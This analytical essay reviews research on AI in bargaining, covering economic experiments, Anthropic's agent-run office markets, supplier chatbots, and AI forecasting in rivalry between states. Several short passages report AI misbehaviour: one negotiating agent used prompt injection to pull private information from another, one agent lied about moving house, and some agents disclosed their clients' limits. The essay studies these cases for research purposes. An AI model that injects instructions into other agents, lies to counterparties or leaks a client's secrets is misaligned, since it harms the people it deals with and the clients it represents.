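Theory predicts this pattern because an informed player always wants the other side to think the sum is small. Suppose every deal is an equal split. With $6 to divide, an honest informed player keeps $3. By bargaining as if there were only $5, the same player could pay $2.50 and keep $3.50. This bluff is profitable on average unless talks over $5 fail at least one time in seven, because six-sevenths of $3.50 is $3. By the same reasoning, talks over smaller sums must fail even more often. Less money is lost to failed talks if the uninformed player settles for $2 whenever the sum is $4 or more, but then the larger sums are divided unequally. In the experiment, failure rates for sums between $2 and $4 were close to the equal-split prediction. However, almost one in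 five talks over $6 also failed, which neither version of the theory predicts.

Camerer and colleagues then tested whether a program could predict failed talks while a round was still under way. They gave it 34 features of the players' behaviour, such as the gap between their positions, the time since the last move and who had moved first. They trained it on seven of the eight experimental sessions and tested it on the remaining one. After the first two seconds, its predictions were about as accurate with behaviour alone as with the true sum alone. They were more accurate with both than with only the sum, so the players' behaviour held information about failure that the sum did not.

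The predictions were still fairly weak. Given one failed round and one successful round, the program would have rated the failed one as riskier at most about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The researchers used a simple statistical method on data from 2011 and 2012. The players exchanged no words, and the researchers expect that longer talks with speech and facial expressions would be easier to predict.

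Some of the warning signs are unsurprising, such as a wide gap between the two positions. Opening moves also predicted the outcome, even late in the round. When the uninformed player's first demand was $1 higher, a deal was about 5 percentage points less likely, and if there was one, the player got only 3 or 4 cents more. When the informed player's first offer was $1 higher, the uninformed player ended up with about 40 cents more, even after accounting for the size of the sum. These are correlations, so they don't prove that a different opening would have changed the result.

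Camerer and colleagues suggest using such forecasts to offer bargainers "course corrections" before talks break down. They also point out that players who knew the warning signs should change their behaviour to avoid costly failures, after which the signs would no longer predict anything. But an informed player who thought the other side was using a program to estimate the sum would have a reason to hide it, and could do so by opening with a low offer whatever the sum was. Nobody in the experiment saw a forecast, so the experiment's results don't show which response would be more common.

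### Detecting broken promises

Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy studied prediction at much higher stakes in *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback* (2023). They used recordings of *Golden Balls*, a British television show in which two contestants discuss a jackpot, often worth thousands of pounds, and then each secretly choose to split it or steal it. If only one steals, that contestant takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. More than 600 people who watched the conversations predicted the contestants' choices correctly 51 to 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. An algorithm was correct about 74 per cent of the time. Its warnings influenced viewers more when shown before the video than after it.

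An accuracy of 74 per cent would be less useful in a market where most people are honest. Suppose one seller in ten lies about the lowest price they would accept, and an algorithm correctly classifies 74 per cent of liars and 74 per cent of honest sellers. Out of 1,000 sellers, it would correctly flag 74 of the 100 liars and wrongly flag 234 of the 900 honest ones. About three-quarters of the flagged sellers would be honest, and a buyer who walked away from all of them would lose many good deals.

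The contestants were trying to convince each other and had no reason to disguise the signs that an algorithm would later detect. A bargainer who expected an algorithm to analyse the conversation could rehearse with a similar algorithm or say less. Newer AI systems may well detect lies better than this algorithm did, but they could also help people prepare more convincing lies.

### Refusing money to teach an AI

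Someone who knows that an AI is learning from their choices might refuse a low offer to make the AI overestimate their reservation price. They might also refuse it to teach the AI to treat people fairly, or because they distrust the other side. All three motives can produce the same refusal, but they would lead to different behaviour in other situations. If only strangers will deal with the AI later, a person no longer has a reason to deceive it but still has a reason to teach it fairness. Distrust should affect how people treat an AI even when it isn't learning.

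*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) tested whether people play the ultimatum game differently when their answers will train an AI. In the first experiment, 213 people each responded to 24 proposals for dividing $10, half supposedly from an AI and half from other people. About half of the participants learned that their answers would train an AI that they would meet in a later session. These participants rejected offers of $3 or less more often than the others did. The reported statistics imply a difference of about 0.36 standard deviations, which is fairly small. The two groups did not differ significantly in how they responded to offers of $4 or more.

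Someone who rejected every offer of $3 or less gave up only about 5 cents on average, because the bonus was 5 per cent of what a participant earned in one randomly chosen round. The bonus rate would triple in the later session, so participants had a selfish reason to train the AI well. They were in much the same position as the responders in Nowak and colleagues' simulation, who gain by turning down low offers because proposers hear about the deals they accept.

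However, people also rejected more unfair offers in a second experiment, where they were training an AI that only others would meet, so a selfish reason doesn't seem to have been necessary. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) found the same across five experiments in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. People who had trained an AI continued to behave differently in a later session, even though they knew their answers would no longer train anything. Three further experiments in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) suggest that the refusals are more intuitive than calculated.

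This evidence suggests that participants were trying to teach the AI rather than deceive it. However, they may have acted differently because they felt watched. In the first experiment, only those who were training an AI saw a picture of a webcam and a reminder that the AI would learn from their choices. A comparison group that knew it was being recorded, but not for training, would help separate the two effects.

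The motive makes little difference to a company that uses such data to forecast what people will accept. Its AI would overestimate their reservation prices if they later returned to their old behaviour. If the new behaviour became a habit, the forecast would be accurate, but only because the training had made people tougher bargainers.

People may deceive machines more readily than they deceive each other. Treiman and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Cohn, Gesche and Maréchal, who found that people were more likely to cheat in a coin-tossing task when they reported their results to a machine than to a person. Cheating in that task meant lying outright for money, while refusing an offer is at most an indirect way to mislead. The ultimatum game experiments gave people little to gain from deception, so they are weak evidence about what people would do when negotiating a salary or buying a house.

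### Bargaining with someone who uses an AI

People may also change their behaviour because the other side has handed its decision to an AI. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues studied this in an online experiment with 3,552 people (*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, 2025). Of these, 2,905 played five games and 647 judged the results. ChatGPT made some decisions on behalf of real participants, who kept the money. The players made each decision once and got no feedback between games. They earned £7 an hour on average, or about £2 for a typical session.

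| Decision | When the other person decides | When ChatGPT decides for that person |
|---|---|---|
| Average offer in the ultimatum game, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |
| Lowest offer they would accept, out of 10 | 4.12 | 4.17 |
| Share who trust the partner with money | 74% | 62% |
| Amount returned to a partner who trusted them, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Share who cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
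| Share who pick the most popular of five planets when both players gain by matching | 69% | 60% |

The last row measures predictability, since the players could match only by guessing each other's choices. People became harder to predict when they faced an AI, even though nobody was trying to forecast their choices and they had no reason to hide them.

Dvorak and colleagues suggest that the most natural explanation is a general lack of trust. That fits the third and fifth rows, where players risk losing money if their partner lets them down. It can't explain why people returned less to a partner who had already trusted them, because by then they faced no risk. Participants said they cared less about equality when an AI made the decision, which fits that result better. People may have made lower ultimatum offers because of this attitude, or because they guessed, correctly, that ChatGPT would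 accept less than a person would.

People's distrust of ChatGPT was mistaken in the prisoner's dilemma, where it always cooperated, but justified when they could entrust it with money, because it was not very trustworthy there. The experiment used a version from January 2023, so its decisions are weak evidence of how current models behave. People may also react differently now that many more of them use AI.

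The penalty disappeared when people couldn't tell whether they were dealing with a person or an AI. They then behaved as if they were dealing with a person, although they expected others to use the AI. This gives a bargainer who uses an AI a reason to hide it, and some participants seem to have noticed. Participants handed 41 per cent of their decisions to ChatGPT when they could do so secretly and 38 per cent when the other side would know. The judges generally couldn't tell ChatGPT's decisions from human ones unless they also saw written explanations.

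In bargaining itself, the penalty was less than 3 per cent of the sum. Evidence on how people respond to an AI's offers is mixed. According to Treiman and colleagues, most earlier studies found that people accept unfair offers more readily from an AI than from a person, but their own first experiment found no significant difference. The European's *People act more rationally when they think they are dealing with AI* reports an experiment from University College Dublin in which people were more likely to accept 10 cents out of a dollar when they thought the offer came from an AI. If that holds for larger sums, sellers might want buyers to think an AI sets the prices.

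### Playing repeatedly against an AI

Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, tested a newer model, GPT-5.2, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with 234 participants at two British universities. Each person played seven games, and after every round there was an 80 per cent chance that the game would continue. In each round, players earned 30 points each if both cooperated and 17 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 points and the cooperator earned none. Participants were paid 8 pence a point for one randomly chosen game and earned £14.89 on average, including £5 for taking part.

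Participants who played against the AI without communicating cooperated in 49 per cent of rounds. The rate was 84 per cent for those who chatted with the AI once before each game and 85 per cent for those who chatted with it before every round. A fourth group played with another person, chatted before every round, and cooperated in 76 per cent of rounds. Anwar and Georgalos also estimated which strategies best fitted the participants' choices.

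| Participant's strategy | AI partner, no chat | AI partner, chat every round | Human partner, chat every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 40% | 6% | 5% |
| Always cooperate | 6% | 40% | 15% |
| Copy the partner's last move | 9% | 0% | 40% |
| Cooperate until the partner defects, then always defect | 40% | 12% | 28% |
| Two other conditional strategies | 5% | 42% | 12% |

When they could chat every round, people seemed to copy a human partner's moves but to cooperate with the AI whatever it did. The evidence that they copied the AI less is strong (p = 0.001), but the evidence that they cooperated unconditionally with it more often is weaker (p = 0.062). The cooperative strategies in the table also call for the same moves until somebody defects, and only 16 per cent of rounds with the chatting AI came after a defection, compared with 28.5 per cent of rounds with a human partner.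 Some people who appeared to cooperate unconditionally may therefore never have had a reason to retaliate. The two groups also came from different universities, and the chats with the AI could last three times as long.

The AI was easy to predict. It nearly always began by cooperating, rarely defected first and usually told participants what rule it would follow, so those who chatted with it nearly knew its strategy. But chatting also let participants make promises of their own, and earlier experiments had found large effects of chat between people, so the benefit of chat here can't all come from the AI's predictability.

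Both sides' messages predicted their behaviour, but threats were much less reliable than promises. In the games with a chat every round, players who had promised to cooperate if their partner did kept their word 98 per cent of the time. Players who had threatened to punish a defection carried out the threat only half the time. Anwar and Georgalos present this as a finding about the participants, but the figures combine messages from people and the AI. Their counts imply that people made only about 14 of the roughly 560 threats in those games. The threat figure is therefore mainly evidence that GPT-5.2 often failed to carry out its threats, which a rival with access to its record could exploit.

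Without a chat, people cooperated with the AI in the first round of only 50 to 65 per cent of games, while the AI cooperated in at least 98 per cent. When cooperation broke down, the person almost always defected first. People may have distrusted the AI or seen a chance to exploit it, but the experiment didn't measure their expectations. They probably weren't trying to teach the AI, because they faced a fresh copy of it in each game.

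People's behaviour also changed with experience. Without a chat, the share of rounds in which both sides cooperated rose from 34 per cent in the first three games to 52 per cent in the last three. With a chat every round, participants cooperated 8 percentage points more with the AI than with a person over the whole experiment, but only 3 points more in the last three games. Short experiments can exaggerate differences that fade once people know their partner better. This applies especially to Dvorak and colleagues' games, because players never found out what the AI had done.

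## Markets where AI agents have traded for people

A few companies have let AI negotiate over real goods and contracts. Their results are a first test of a prediction by the law professor Horst Eidenmüller in *Game Over* (2024). He expects AI to make reservation prices much harder to hide, because software will profile the other side, search public records for its alternatives and perhaps detect lies from facial movements. Once both sides can see the range of possible deals, he expects them to agree quickly to split the difference.

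Eidenmüller doubts that most negotiations will end this way. Large businesses can afford specialised tools and have the data to train them, so they will know more than the people they deal with and could take nearly the whole surplus. Even if nobody had any secrets, a large business could still change the range of prices both sides would accept. Suppose a supplier will accept anything above $40 and a retailer will pay up to $100, so that an equal split gives a price of $70. If the retailer finds another supplier who will sell for $60, it won't pay the first more than $60, and the equal split falls to $50.

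In Miceli-Barone and colleagues' experiment, AI agents that knew both sides' limits got the worse price, so better information does not help every AI agent in bargaining.

### A market for employees' belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a trial with real goods in December 2025. Claude, the company's AI model, interviewed 69 employees in the San Francisco office for less than ten minutes each. It asked what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agents should negotiate. Each employee had $100 to spend. The agents then advertised, made offers and closed deals on the office's Slack without consulting anyone.

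Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, instead. In one of the all-Opus markets, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods. The deals in the other three markets, including those used to compare the two models, were hypothetical, but participants didn't know which market was real until they had completed a survey.

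Employees with Opus completed about two more deals each than those with Haiku. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. Both figures are 12 to 13 per cent of the $20.05 average price. These price differences may overstate the difference in bargaining skill, because the agents chose which deals to make and Opus may have found better opportunities.

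Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no detectable effect. Aggressive sellers' items went for about $6 more, but these sellers had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic accounted for the asking prices, the difference shrank to about $1 and was not statistically significant. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less. Employees chose their own instructions, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison of models. Anthropic notes that the result is somewhat at odds with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which people's prompts affected how well their agents performed.

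The employees with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. In the survey, participants saw what their agents had bought and sold in all four markets and ranked the results. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. That difference could easily be due to chance, though the group is too small to rule out a moderate preference for Opus. Participants also rated the two models' deals as equally fair. People who can't tell that their agent bargained badly have little reason to pay for a better one, or to ask what it told the other side.

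### What the agents gave away

Some agents revealed limits that a careful negotiator would have kept private. One agent, which an employee had asked to talk like a cowboy down on his luck, advertised for a bicycle and said it had "up to $100" to spend. That was the employee's whole starting budget, and no seller had named a price yet. A seller's agent then asked $75 for a folding bike that needed repairs, and they settled on $65. Another agent offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls and said in the same message that it could spend anything under $5. Both agents ran on Opus, so using the stronger model did not prevent such disclosures. Anthropic chose these examples for their charm, and they don't show how common the behaviour was or whether it raised the price.

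A revealed limit helps the other side only if they use it. Anthropic reported that in Project Vend, an earlier trial in which Claude ran a small shop in its office, a customer offered $100 for a $15 item and Claude didn't take up the offer. People have been quicker to exploit AI sellers. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), journalists at The Wall Street Journal talked an AI agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock. Customers who can keep talking to the same agent can try different arguments until one works, which gives them some of the benefits of simulating it.

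The exchanges that Anthropic published from Project Deal contain no clear bluff about a reservation price. An agent playing a cowboy pleaded poverty while haggling over a bike, but its owner had asked for the act, and it had already advertised its $100. Another agent falsely blamed a late reply on moving house. The lie gave it no obvious advantage, and Anthropic suspects that the model was imitating a person online. The setting probably discouraged bluffing, because the participants worked together. One told Claude that it was important to seem nice and not like a haggler. People selling cars to strangers might give their agents different instructions.

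Project Deal also doesn't show that Opus did better by reading the other side. When Opus sold a lab-grown ruby, it asked for $60, and competing buyers pushed the price up to $65. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and came down to $35. A higher opening price and more interested buyers could explain the whole difference.

Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 a deal from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. Much of this $5.55 gap probably reflects differences in what these pairs traded, since Anthropic attributes only $2.45 to the buyer's model when it compares the same items. The gap alone therefore doesn't show that the stronger model detected the weaker one.

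These prices don't support Eidenmüller's scenario, in which both sides can see the range of acceptable prices and quickly agree on the middle. In two of the markets, the same seller sold the same broken bike to the same buyer, for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. If the agents had worked out each other's limits and split the difference, the two prices should have been about the same.

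### Agents that don't know their own clients

In Project Swap, which Anthropic published in September 2026, employees at six offices each brought a book to give away. An agent chatted with each person for about five minutes about what they liked to read, then pitched their book on an open trading floor and haggled for another. Each participant also ranked ten books so that Anthropic could compare their ranking with the agent's.

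The two rankings agreed on 61 per cent of pairs. Ten books make 45 pairs, so a typical agent got about 27 right, while guessing would get 22 or 23. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but it is a weak basis for trading on someone's behalf. The agents traded well given what they knew, and the market fell short mostly because they knew too little about the people they represented. In Project Deal, one participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

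Knowing a rival agent's strategy would not fix this problem. Suppose an agent wrongly believes that its client prefers thrillers to biographies. Someone who could read the agent's code would learn that it will accept a thriller. They could then offer one and get a deal, even though the client would have preferred a biography. Better information about rival agents could therefore lead to agreement more often while adding little to what their clients gain.

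Anthropic also re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. As Colliander reports in *AI ska förhandla din lön* (2026), 201 employees took part, and half of the agents were told to be ruthless. The others were also supposed to make sure that everyone got a book they liked. The ruthless agents did only 0.02 better on a scale from 0 to 1, while upgrading an agent from Haiku to Opus improved its results by six times as much.

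Some of the cooperative agents knowingly accepted books that ranked lower on their lists so that everyone would get one, according to 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026). A ruthless agent that could identify these agents in advance might have gained more, as selfish people do from visibly moral AI in Ao and Wu's model. But Project Swap, Project Deal and the supplier negotiations described below did not vary what agents knew about each other's strategies, so none of them can show whether such knowledge makes deals more likely or gives agents more reason to hide their strategies.

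### Suppliers who bargain with software

In 2022, Walmart's international division began using a chatbot from the Californian company Pactum to renegotiate 89 of Walmart's more than 100,000 supplier contracts. According to Eidenmüller, the chatbot asked for discounts for early payment, or for more time to pay. In return, suppliers could get 30, 60 or 90 days' notice before Walmart ended a contract, which it could otherwise do immediately. Walmart also offered some suppliers a chance to sell it more in exchange for lower prices. A script led each supplier through a fixed set of options.

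Walmart reported agreements with 64 per cent of the participating suppliers, average savings of 1.5 per cent on the spending involved, and payment terms extended to an average of 35 days. These are the company's own figures, and they don't show how well human buyers would have done with the same suppliers. For some of the other 36 per cent, no option on the menu may have been good for both sides, so the lack of a deal wasn't necessarily a failure of bargaining.

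Neither side could see the other's preferences, and Walmart used the menu partly to learn about its suppliers. A supplier that gives a larger discount in return for 90 days' notice reveals how much it fears losing the contract suddenly. Walmart could use this information in the next renegotiation, and a supplier that expected this might choose a shorter notice period than it wanted. Nobody has reported whether any supplier did this. The case fits Eidenmüller's prediction that powerful companies will replace haggling with a short list of options. But savings of 1.5 per cent suggest that Walmart did not take nearly all the surplus, unless there was very little to take.

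Eidenmüller also cites a 2023 demonstration in which software from the British company Luminance negotiated a non-disclosure agreement without human help. The same software acted for both sides, so the demonstration is little evidence of how it would handle a rival.

Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) summarises more independent evidence, from simulations by academic researchers. Sellers whose agents were weaker than the buyers' made up to 14 per cent less profit than when the agents were equally capable. Buyers with weaker agents paid about 2 per cent more. These figures reflect differences in the agents' overall ability, and don't separate skill at reading the other side from other skills.

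In one of the simulated sales, a buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone, but the agent agreed to pay $900. A seller who had learned the buyer's $500 limit would have badly underestimated what the agent would accept. When agents are this unreliable, knowing the client's reservation price is much less useful than knowing the agent's strategy. Newer models may well make such mistakes less often.

Colliander reports that Michelle Vaccaro, who led the competition with 180,000 negotiations, told the Financial Times that powerful models could give negotiating skill to people who could never afford a representative. But she thinks gaps in bargaining power could grow if the strongest agents go mainly to those with the most resources. The trials with real goods can't show which will happen, because Anthropic assigned the models and nobody had to pay for a better one.

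### How candid an agent should be

In October 2026, Anthropic was asking law firms how lawyers press a client's case while respecting that the outcome should be reasonable, according to the Financial Times report that Colliander relays. The company had explored having users sign a document that sets out the agent's task and the rules it must follow. It was considering how often an agent should consult its client, and how to make it suspicious enough of other agents without making it paranoid. 凤凰网 adds that Anthropic was studying "negotiation norms" for dealings between models, and that the company declined to comment.

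Agents have some reason to treat an opponent's messages with caution. In one negotiation in Vaccaro's study, an agent tried to extract private information from its opponent by prompt injection, which means planting instructions in a message for the other model to follow. An agent that followed them would reveal its client's secret without the client having chosen to disclose it.

Most of the rules Anthropic's researchers cite for human agents concern duties to the client. American stockbrokers, for example, must seek the best available price, and brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. The researchers suggest that AI agents may need similar certification and a test of whether they have understood their clients, but these measures would not settle what an agent owes the other side.

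A rule that let agents stay silent but not lie might not protect a client's reservation price, because silence can be revealing, as it was for Grossman's apple sellers. To keep the price secret, an agent would have to decline every question about what its client would accept, even when truthfully answering no would help. A rule that allowed bluffing would bring back the problem of empty claims.

Businesses could also respond to capable shopping agents by telling them less. Kern (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot*, gives the example of a car dealer, who controls which prices to disclose, through which channels, and on what conditions. The article is an opinion piece built around an interview with the head of CarEdge, which offers automated negotiation to car buyers, so it is better evidence of concern in the industry than of what dealers do. The incentive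 is plausible, though, because a dealer has more to lose by publishing its best price if it expects software to compare every offer with its competitors' offers.

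## Rivalry between states: the historical record and forecasts about AI

A state that expects rivals to study its forces has more ways to hide information than a car dealer who publishes fewer prices because he expects software to compare every offer. The state also has more to lose, because a failed bargain may end in war. There is no public record yet of two states bargaining while AI predicted what each would accept, so the evidence has to come from older technology, forecasting contests and simulations. The nearest precedent is the reconnaissance satellite, which since the early 1960s has let states photograph each other's bases and missile sites from orbit.

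### Watching from orbit

Early and Gartzke (2021), in *Spying from Space*, asked whether these satellites made serious conflict less likely. They studied pairs of states from 1950 to 2010 and found that high-casualty disputes involving military force were significantly less likely when either the potential attacker or the potential target owned satellites. The link was strongest when both did. In an article for the Lowy Institute, they add that satellite owners were less likely to be the target of a major attack, even after accounting for power, distance, alliances and ongoing rivalries.

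Their explanation is mainly about surprise. A state that masses troops on a border knows that its target can see them, and an attack without surprise is riskier. The target has less reason to strike first out of fear.

Satellites could also help an attacker choose where to strike. Early and Gartzke reply that satellites keep working when everyone knows about them, so a state can use the advantage they give openly in talks, and its rival will usually concede something instead of fighting. By contrast, when a traditional spy finds a weakness, the finding is valuable only while it stays secret, because the other side would otherwise repair the weakness. That tempts a state to use the secret in an attack.

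This fits Gibilisco and colleagues' model, in which learning about one's own strength caused wars because the rival didn't see the results. It also means fewer wars may come with worse terms for the observed side. The study counts disputes, so it can't show which side got worse terms.

Nuclear weapons and alliances could also explain the link between satellites and peace. For much of the Cold War, only the United States and the Soviet Union had reconnaissance satellites, and both also had nuclear weapons. Most later owners had nuclear weapons or an ally that did. Few pairs of states therefore had satellites on both sides, and those pairs were mostly nuclear powers and their allies. The causes are hard to separate in China's case. China fought the United States in Korea, fought India in 1962, and clashed with the Soviet Union in 1969. It has fought none of them on a similar scale since it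 launched its first reconnaissance satellites in the 1970s. But it had also tested a nuclear weapon in 1964 and made peace with the United States in 1972, and it invaded Vietnam in 1979, when it already had satellites.

In January 2022, as Russian troops gathered near Ukraine, Early and Gartzke applied their theory to the crisis in an article for Good Authority. They wrote that Russia could not surprise Ukraine with a large invasion, and that Putin might hesitate because of the size of the force he would need without surprise. Russia invaded the following month. One war can't refute a claim about averages, as Gartzke's own comparison with a coin toss implies. But the case illustrates a limit the article also mentions, which is that satellites can show what a state is doing but not why. Photographs of tanks reduced uncertainty about Russia's forces but not about its strategy, because they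 did not show whether Russia would use the tanks if Ukraine and NATO refused its demands.

After the invasion, Gartzke and Early stressed other benefits. Ukrainian soldiers could see where Russia was preparing to strike, and the world could document what happened. These are real benefits in fighting a war, but they don't help states avoid one.

### Answering exposure with new secrecy

Early and Gartzke explain why the satellite result may not carry over to AI. Researchers have struggled to link technology to patterns of war because states adapt, and when a technology has large effects, other states have "incentives to nullify these effects". Satellites are unusually hard to nullify because an army is difficult to hide and obstructing a satellite could start a war. An AI forecast of what a government will accept depends on evidence that is much easier to hide, such as the government's internal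 discussions.

Even satellites led to new secrecy. Muszyński-Sulima (2023), in *Cold War in Space*, argues that they ended the intelligence shortage of the early Cold War. Khrushchev had boasted about his long-range missiles, but American satellite photographs showed that he had far fewer than Washington had feared, and in October 1961 a senior US official announced that America was ahead. The next year, the Soviet Union secretly shipped missiles to Cuba, where an American spy plane found them. Some historians think Khrushchev did this partly because his bluff had been exposed, in which case better intelligence helped to prompt a more dangerous deception.

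The general objection is that states will try to defeat a rival's predictions. If they do, better prediction may lead to more hacking, decoys and secret programmes without reducing private information. In Meirowitz and Sartori's model, keeping a rival uncertain can be rational even when it risks war.

On this view, AI prediction should ease rivalry between unequal states more than between equal ones. A great power with advanced AI could learn what terms a small state would accept and offer just enough, while the small state could do little to hide those terms. Two great powers would keep countering each other's methods and stay about as uncertain as before.

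The satellite record doesn't support this pattern, since the link with peace was strongest when both sides had satellites. This evidence isn't decisive, because satellites seem to work by preventing surprise attacks rather than by revealing reservation prices. A bigger problem is that one-sided prediction also reduces what a strong state stands to lose in a war. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had been buying satellite images from France, which stopped selling them after Iraq invaded Kuwait. According to *When the Enemy Has Our Eyes*, this left the United States with a temporary monopoly, and its satellites revealed a great deal about Iraq's capabilities and battle plans. A state in that position is less likely to fight by mistake but has less reason to avoid fighting. In the strong-or-weak dispute, B likewise took bigger risks when it had less to lose from fighting.

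### Cheaper monitoring and better forecasts

The hopeful case for AI is that it could make agreements easier to monitor. Inspectors are expensive and visit rarely, whereas AI could compare satellite images, shipping records and sensor readings continuously. Cheap monitoring would let states sign short agreements on narrow issues and revise them often. They could also admit a partner they doubted on poor terms and improve the terms as it complied, instead of excluding it. A promise is more credible when others would soon notice a breach and stop honoring their side of the deal.

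Both governments would have to trust the monitor, however. If each runs its own system, the results may differ on whether a breach occurred, and a government can easily dismiss an unwelcome finding that nobody can explain. During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States could show its photographs to the UN Security Council. A program's estimate that a treaty violation was 80 per cent likely would be less persuasive. AI that finds suspicious images for people to check may therefore be more useful in a dispute than AI that judges whether a breach occurred. And monitoring can't protect a deal if a breach would give one side a decisive advantage before the other could respond.

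The other part of the hopeful case is forecasting, where AI has improved quickly. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of the ten best AI systems with a team of ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the AI team trailed by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 points in summer 2026. The summer 2026 gap is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). When Metaculus ranked everyone individually, professionals still took the top four places.

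AI systems also did well in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that AI systems held first, fourth and fifth place on 20 August 2026. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) that they finished first and second.

A second comparison, in Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026), is more disputed. The benchmark compares AI with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that the human forecasts all date from 2024, so newer AI forecasts are being compared with old human ones. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and has a stake in the answer, but the objection is reasonable. It doesn't apply to the Metaculus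 comparison, where the professionals' forecasts were as recent as the AI forecasts.

### Forecasting a rival who hides

Forecasters in these contests predict public events. One question in spring 2026 was how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Tesla had no particular reason to fool the forecasters, and it published the answer soon afterwards. By contrast, a government preparing for war controls much of the evidence, may respond to the forecast, and may never reveal whether the forecast was right.

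*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench, gives another reason for caution. On some questions, the benchmark gives forecasters the current price from a prediction market, which summarises what traders believe. Of the 527 forecasters tested by August, 442 did worse than the price they had been given, and none clearly beat it. This includes the superforecasters, so the weakness isn't peculiar to AI. But it suggests that much of the measured skill lies in using public information, and there may be no informative market price for a rival's secret reservation price.

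A forecast can also lose its value because the rival adapts. Suppose that one crisis in ten ends in an attack. In the past, a troop build-up came before every attack and in one in nine of the crises that ended peacefully, so a build-up meant a 50 per cent chance of attack. Now suppose the rival learns that build-ups win concessions and stages one in a third of the crises in which it does not intend to attack. The chance falls to 25 per cent, but a program trained on the old record would still predict 50 per cent. The rival could also hide a planned attack by holding exercises so often that real preparations no longer stood out.

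The best reply is that human intelligence analysts face the same problem. An AI system that matches leading forecasters on public questions might match leading analysts on secret ones if it had their sources, and it could follow thousands of questions at once. Deception also has to be consistent, and AI may be better than a person at noticing inconsistencies. A state that stages a fake military build-up, for example, must produce plausible fuel deliveries, radio traffic and leave schedules.

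This is a good argument for expecting AI to be useful to intelligence agencies, but a weaker one for expecting peace, because AI that matched the best analysts would still leave plenty of uncertainty. Analysts who could see the Russian build-up in January 2022 disagreed about its purpose. An imperfect forecast can also lead a cautious government to gamble, as the imperfect check did in the strong-or-weak dispute.

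### How AI could make rivals harder to read

States can use AI to make estimates about their rivals, but they will also have to estimate how AI itself will perform. The philosopher Simon Goldstein explains why this is hard in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, and several of the paper's arguments also apply to states that rely on AI. A score on a multiple-choice benchmark doesn't show how likely a system is to win a battle. Developers don't write an AI system's plans and can't easily read them, and a system that behaves predictably in tests may do something surprising elsewhere. New kinds of conflict also have no track record. All this uncertainty makes a bluff more likely to succeed.

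The danger is that both sides will be too confident of winning. In the original dispute over a prize worth 1, each side loses 0.1 by fighting. Both sides prefer some deal to war unless their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 1.2. If A thinks it would win with probability 0.7 and B thinks it would win with probability 0.6, A wants at least 0.6 of the prize and B wants at least 0.5, so no division satisfies both.

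Goldstein gives the optimist's reply that if strength is hard to estimate, it may be equally hard for both sides, and they may then agree about the odds. The strong-or-weak dispute supports this. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that A is strong, but A, like B, doesn't know whether it is. A expects 0.56 on average from fighting, so B offers 0.56 and they never fight, whereas three in ten disputes ended in a fight when A knew its type.

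Goldstein answers that people and AI systems may analyse evidence in very different ways, and that people may be overconfident about beating machines. Both points are weaker for two human governments, which might even use similar AI systems to assess their chances. But each government still has an incentive to bluff, and each can test its own AI but not its rival's. A mediator should worry more about this difference in knowledge than about how mysterious AI is in general.

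AI can also create false evidence. In *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), Edward Geist challenges the idea that AI will lift the fog of war and emphasises its potential for deception. A state might use it to design decoys that fool a rival's image recognition, or to generate convincing fake communications. The rival might not know which of its sources to doubt.

But AI deception can also be stabilising, depending on which facts it hides. Nuclear deterrence depends partly on submarines and mobile missiles that the other side can't find. If AI revealed their positions, a state might hope to destroy them all in a first strike, and its rival might launch early for fear of losing them. Deception that kept these weapons hidden would help to preserve peace. Deception would be harmful if it led a state to believe that an attack was coming when it wasn't, or that it could win with few losses.

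Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay argue in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) that machine learning has made prediction easy for businesses with plenty of good data and clear goals. Militaries at war often have neither, and an enemy that knows its opponent relies on prediction has a reason to corrupt or withhold the data. They expect AI to bring more uncertainty and controversy into military organisations and to make human judgment more important.

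The strength of this argument varies with the kind of data. A rival can change its habits or plant false messages fairly easily, but it can't easily fake an aircraft carrier in front of cameras, radar and infrared sensors that it doesn't control. AI should therefore reveal large physical forces better than intentions, as satellites did in 2022.

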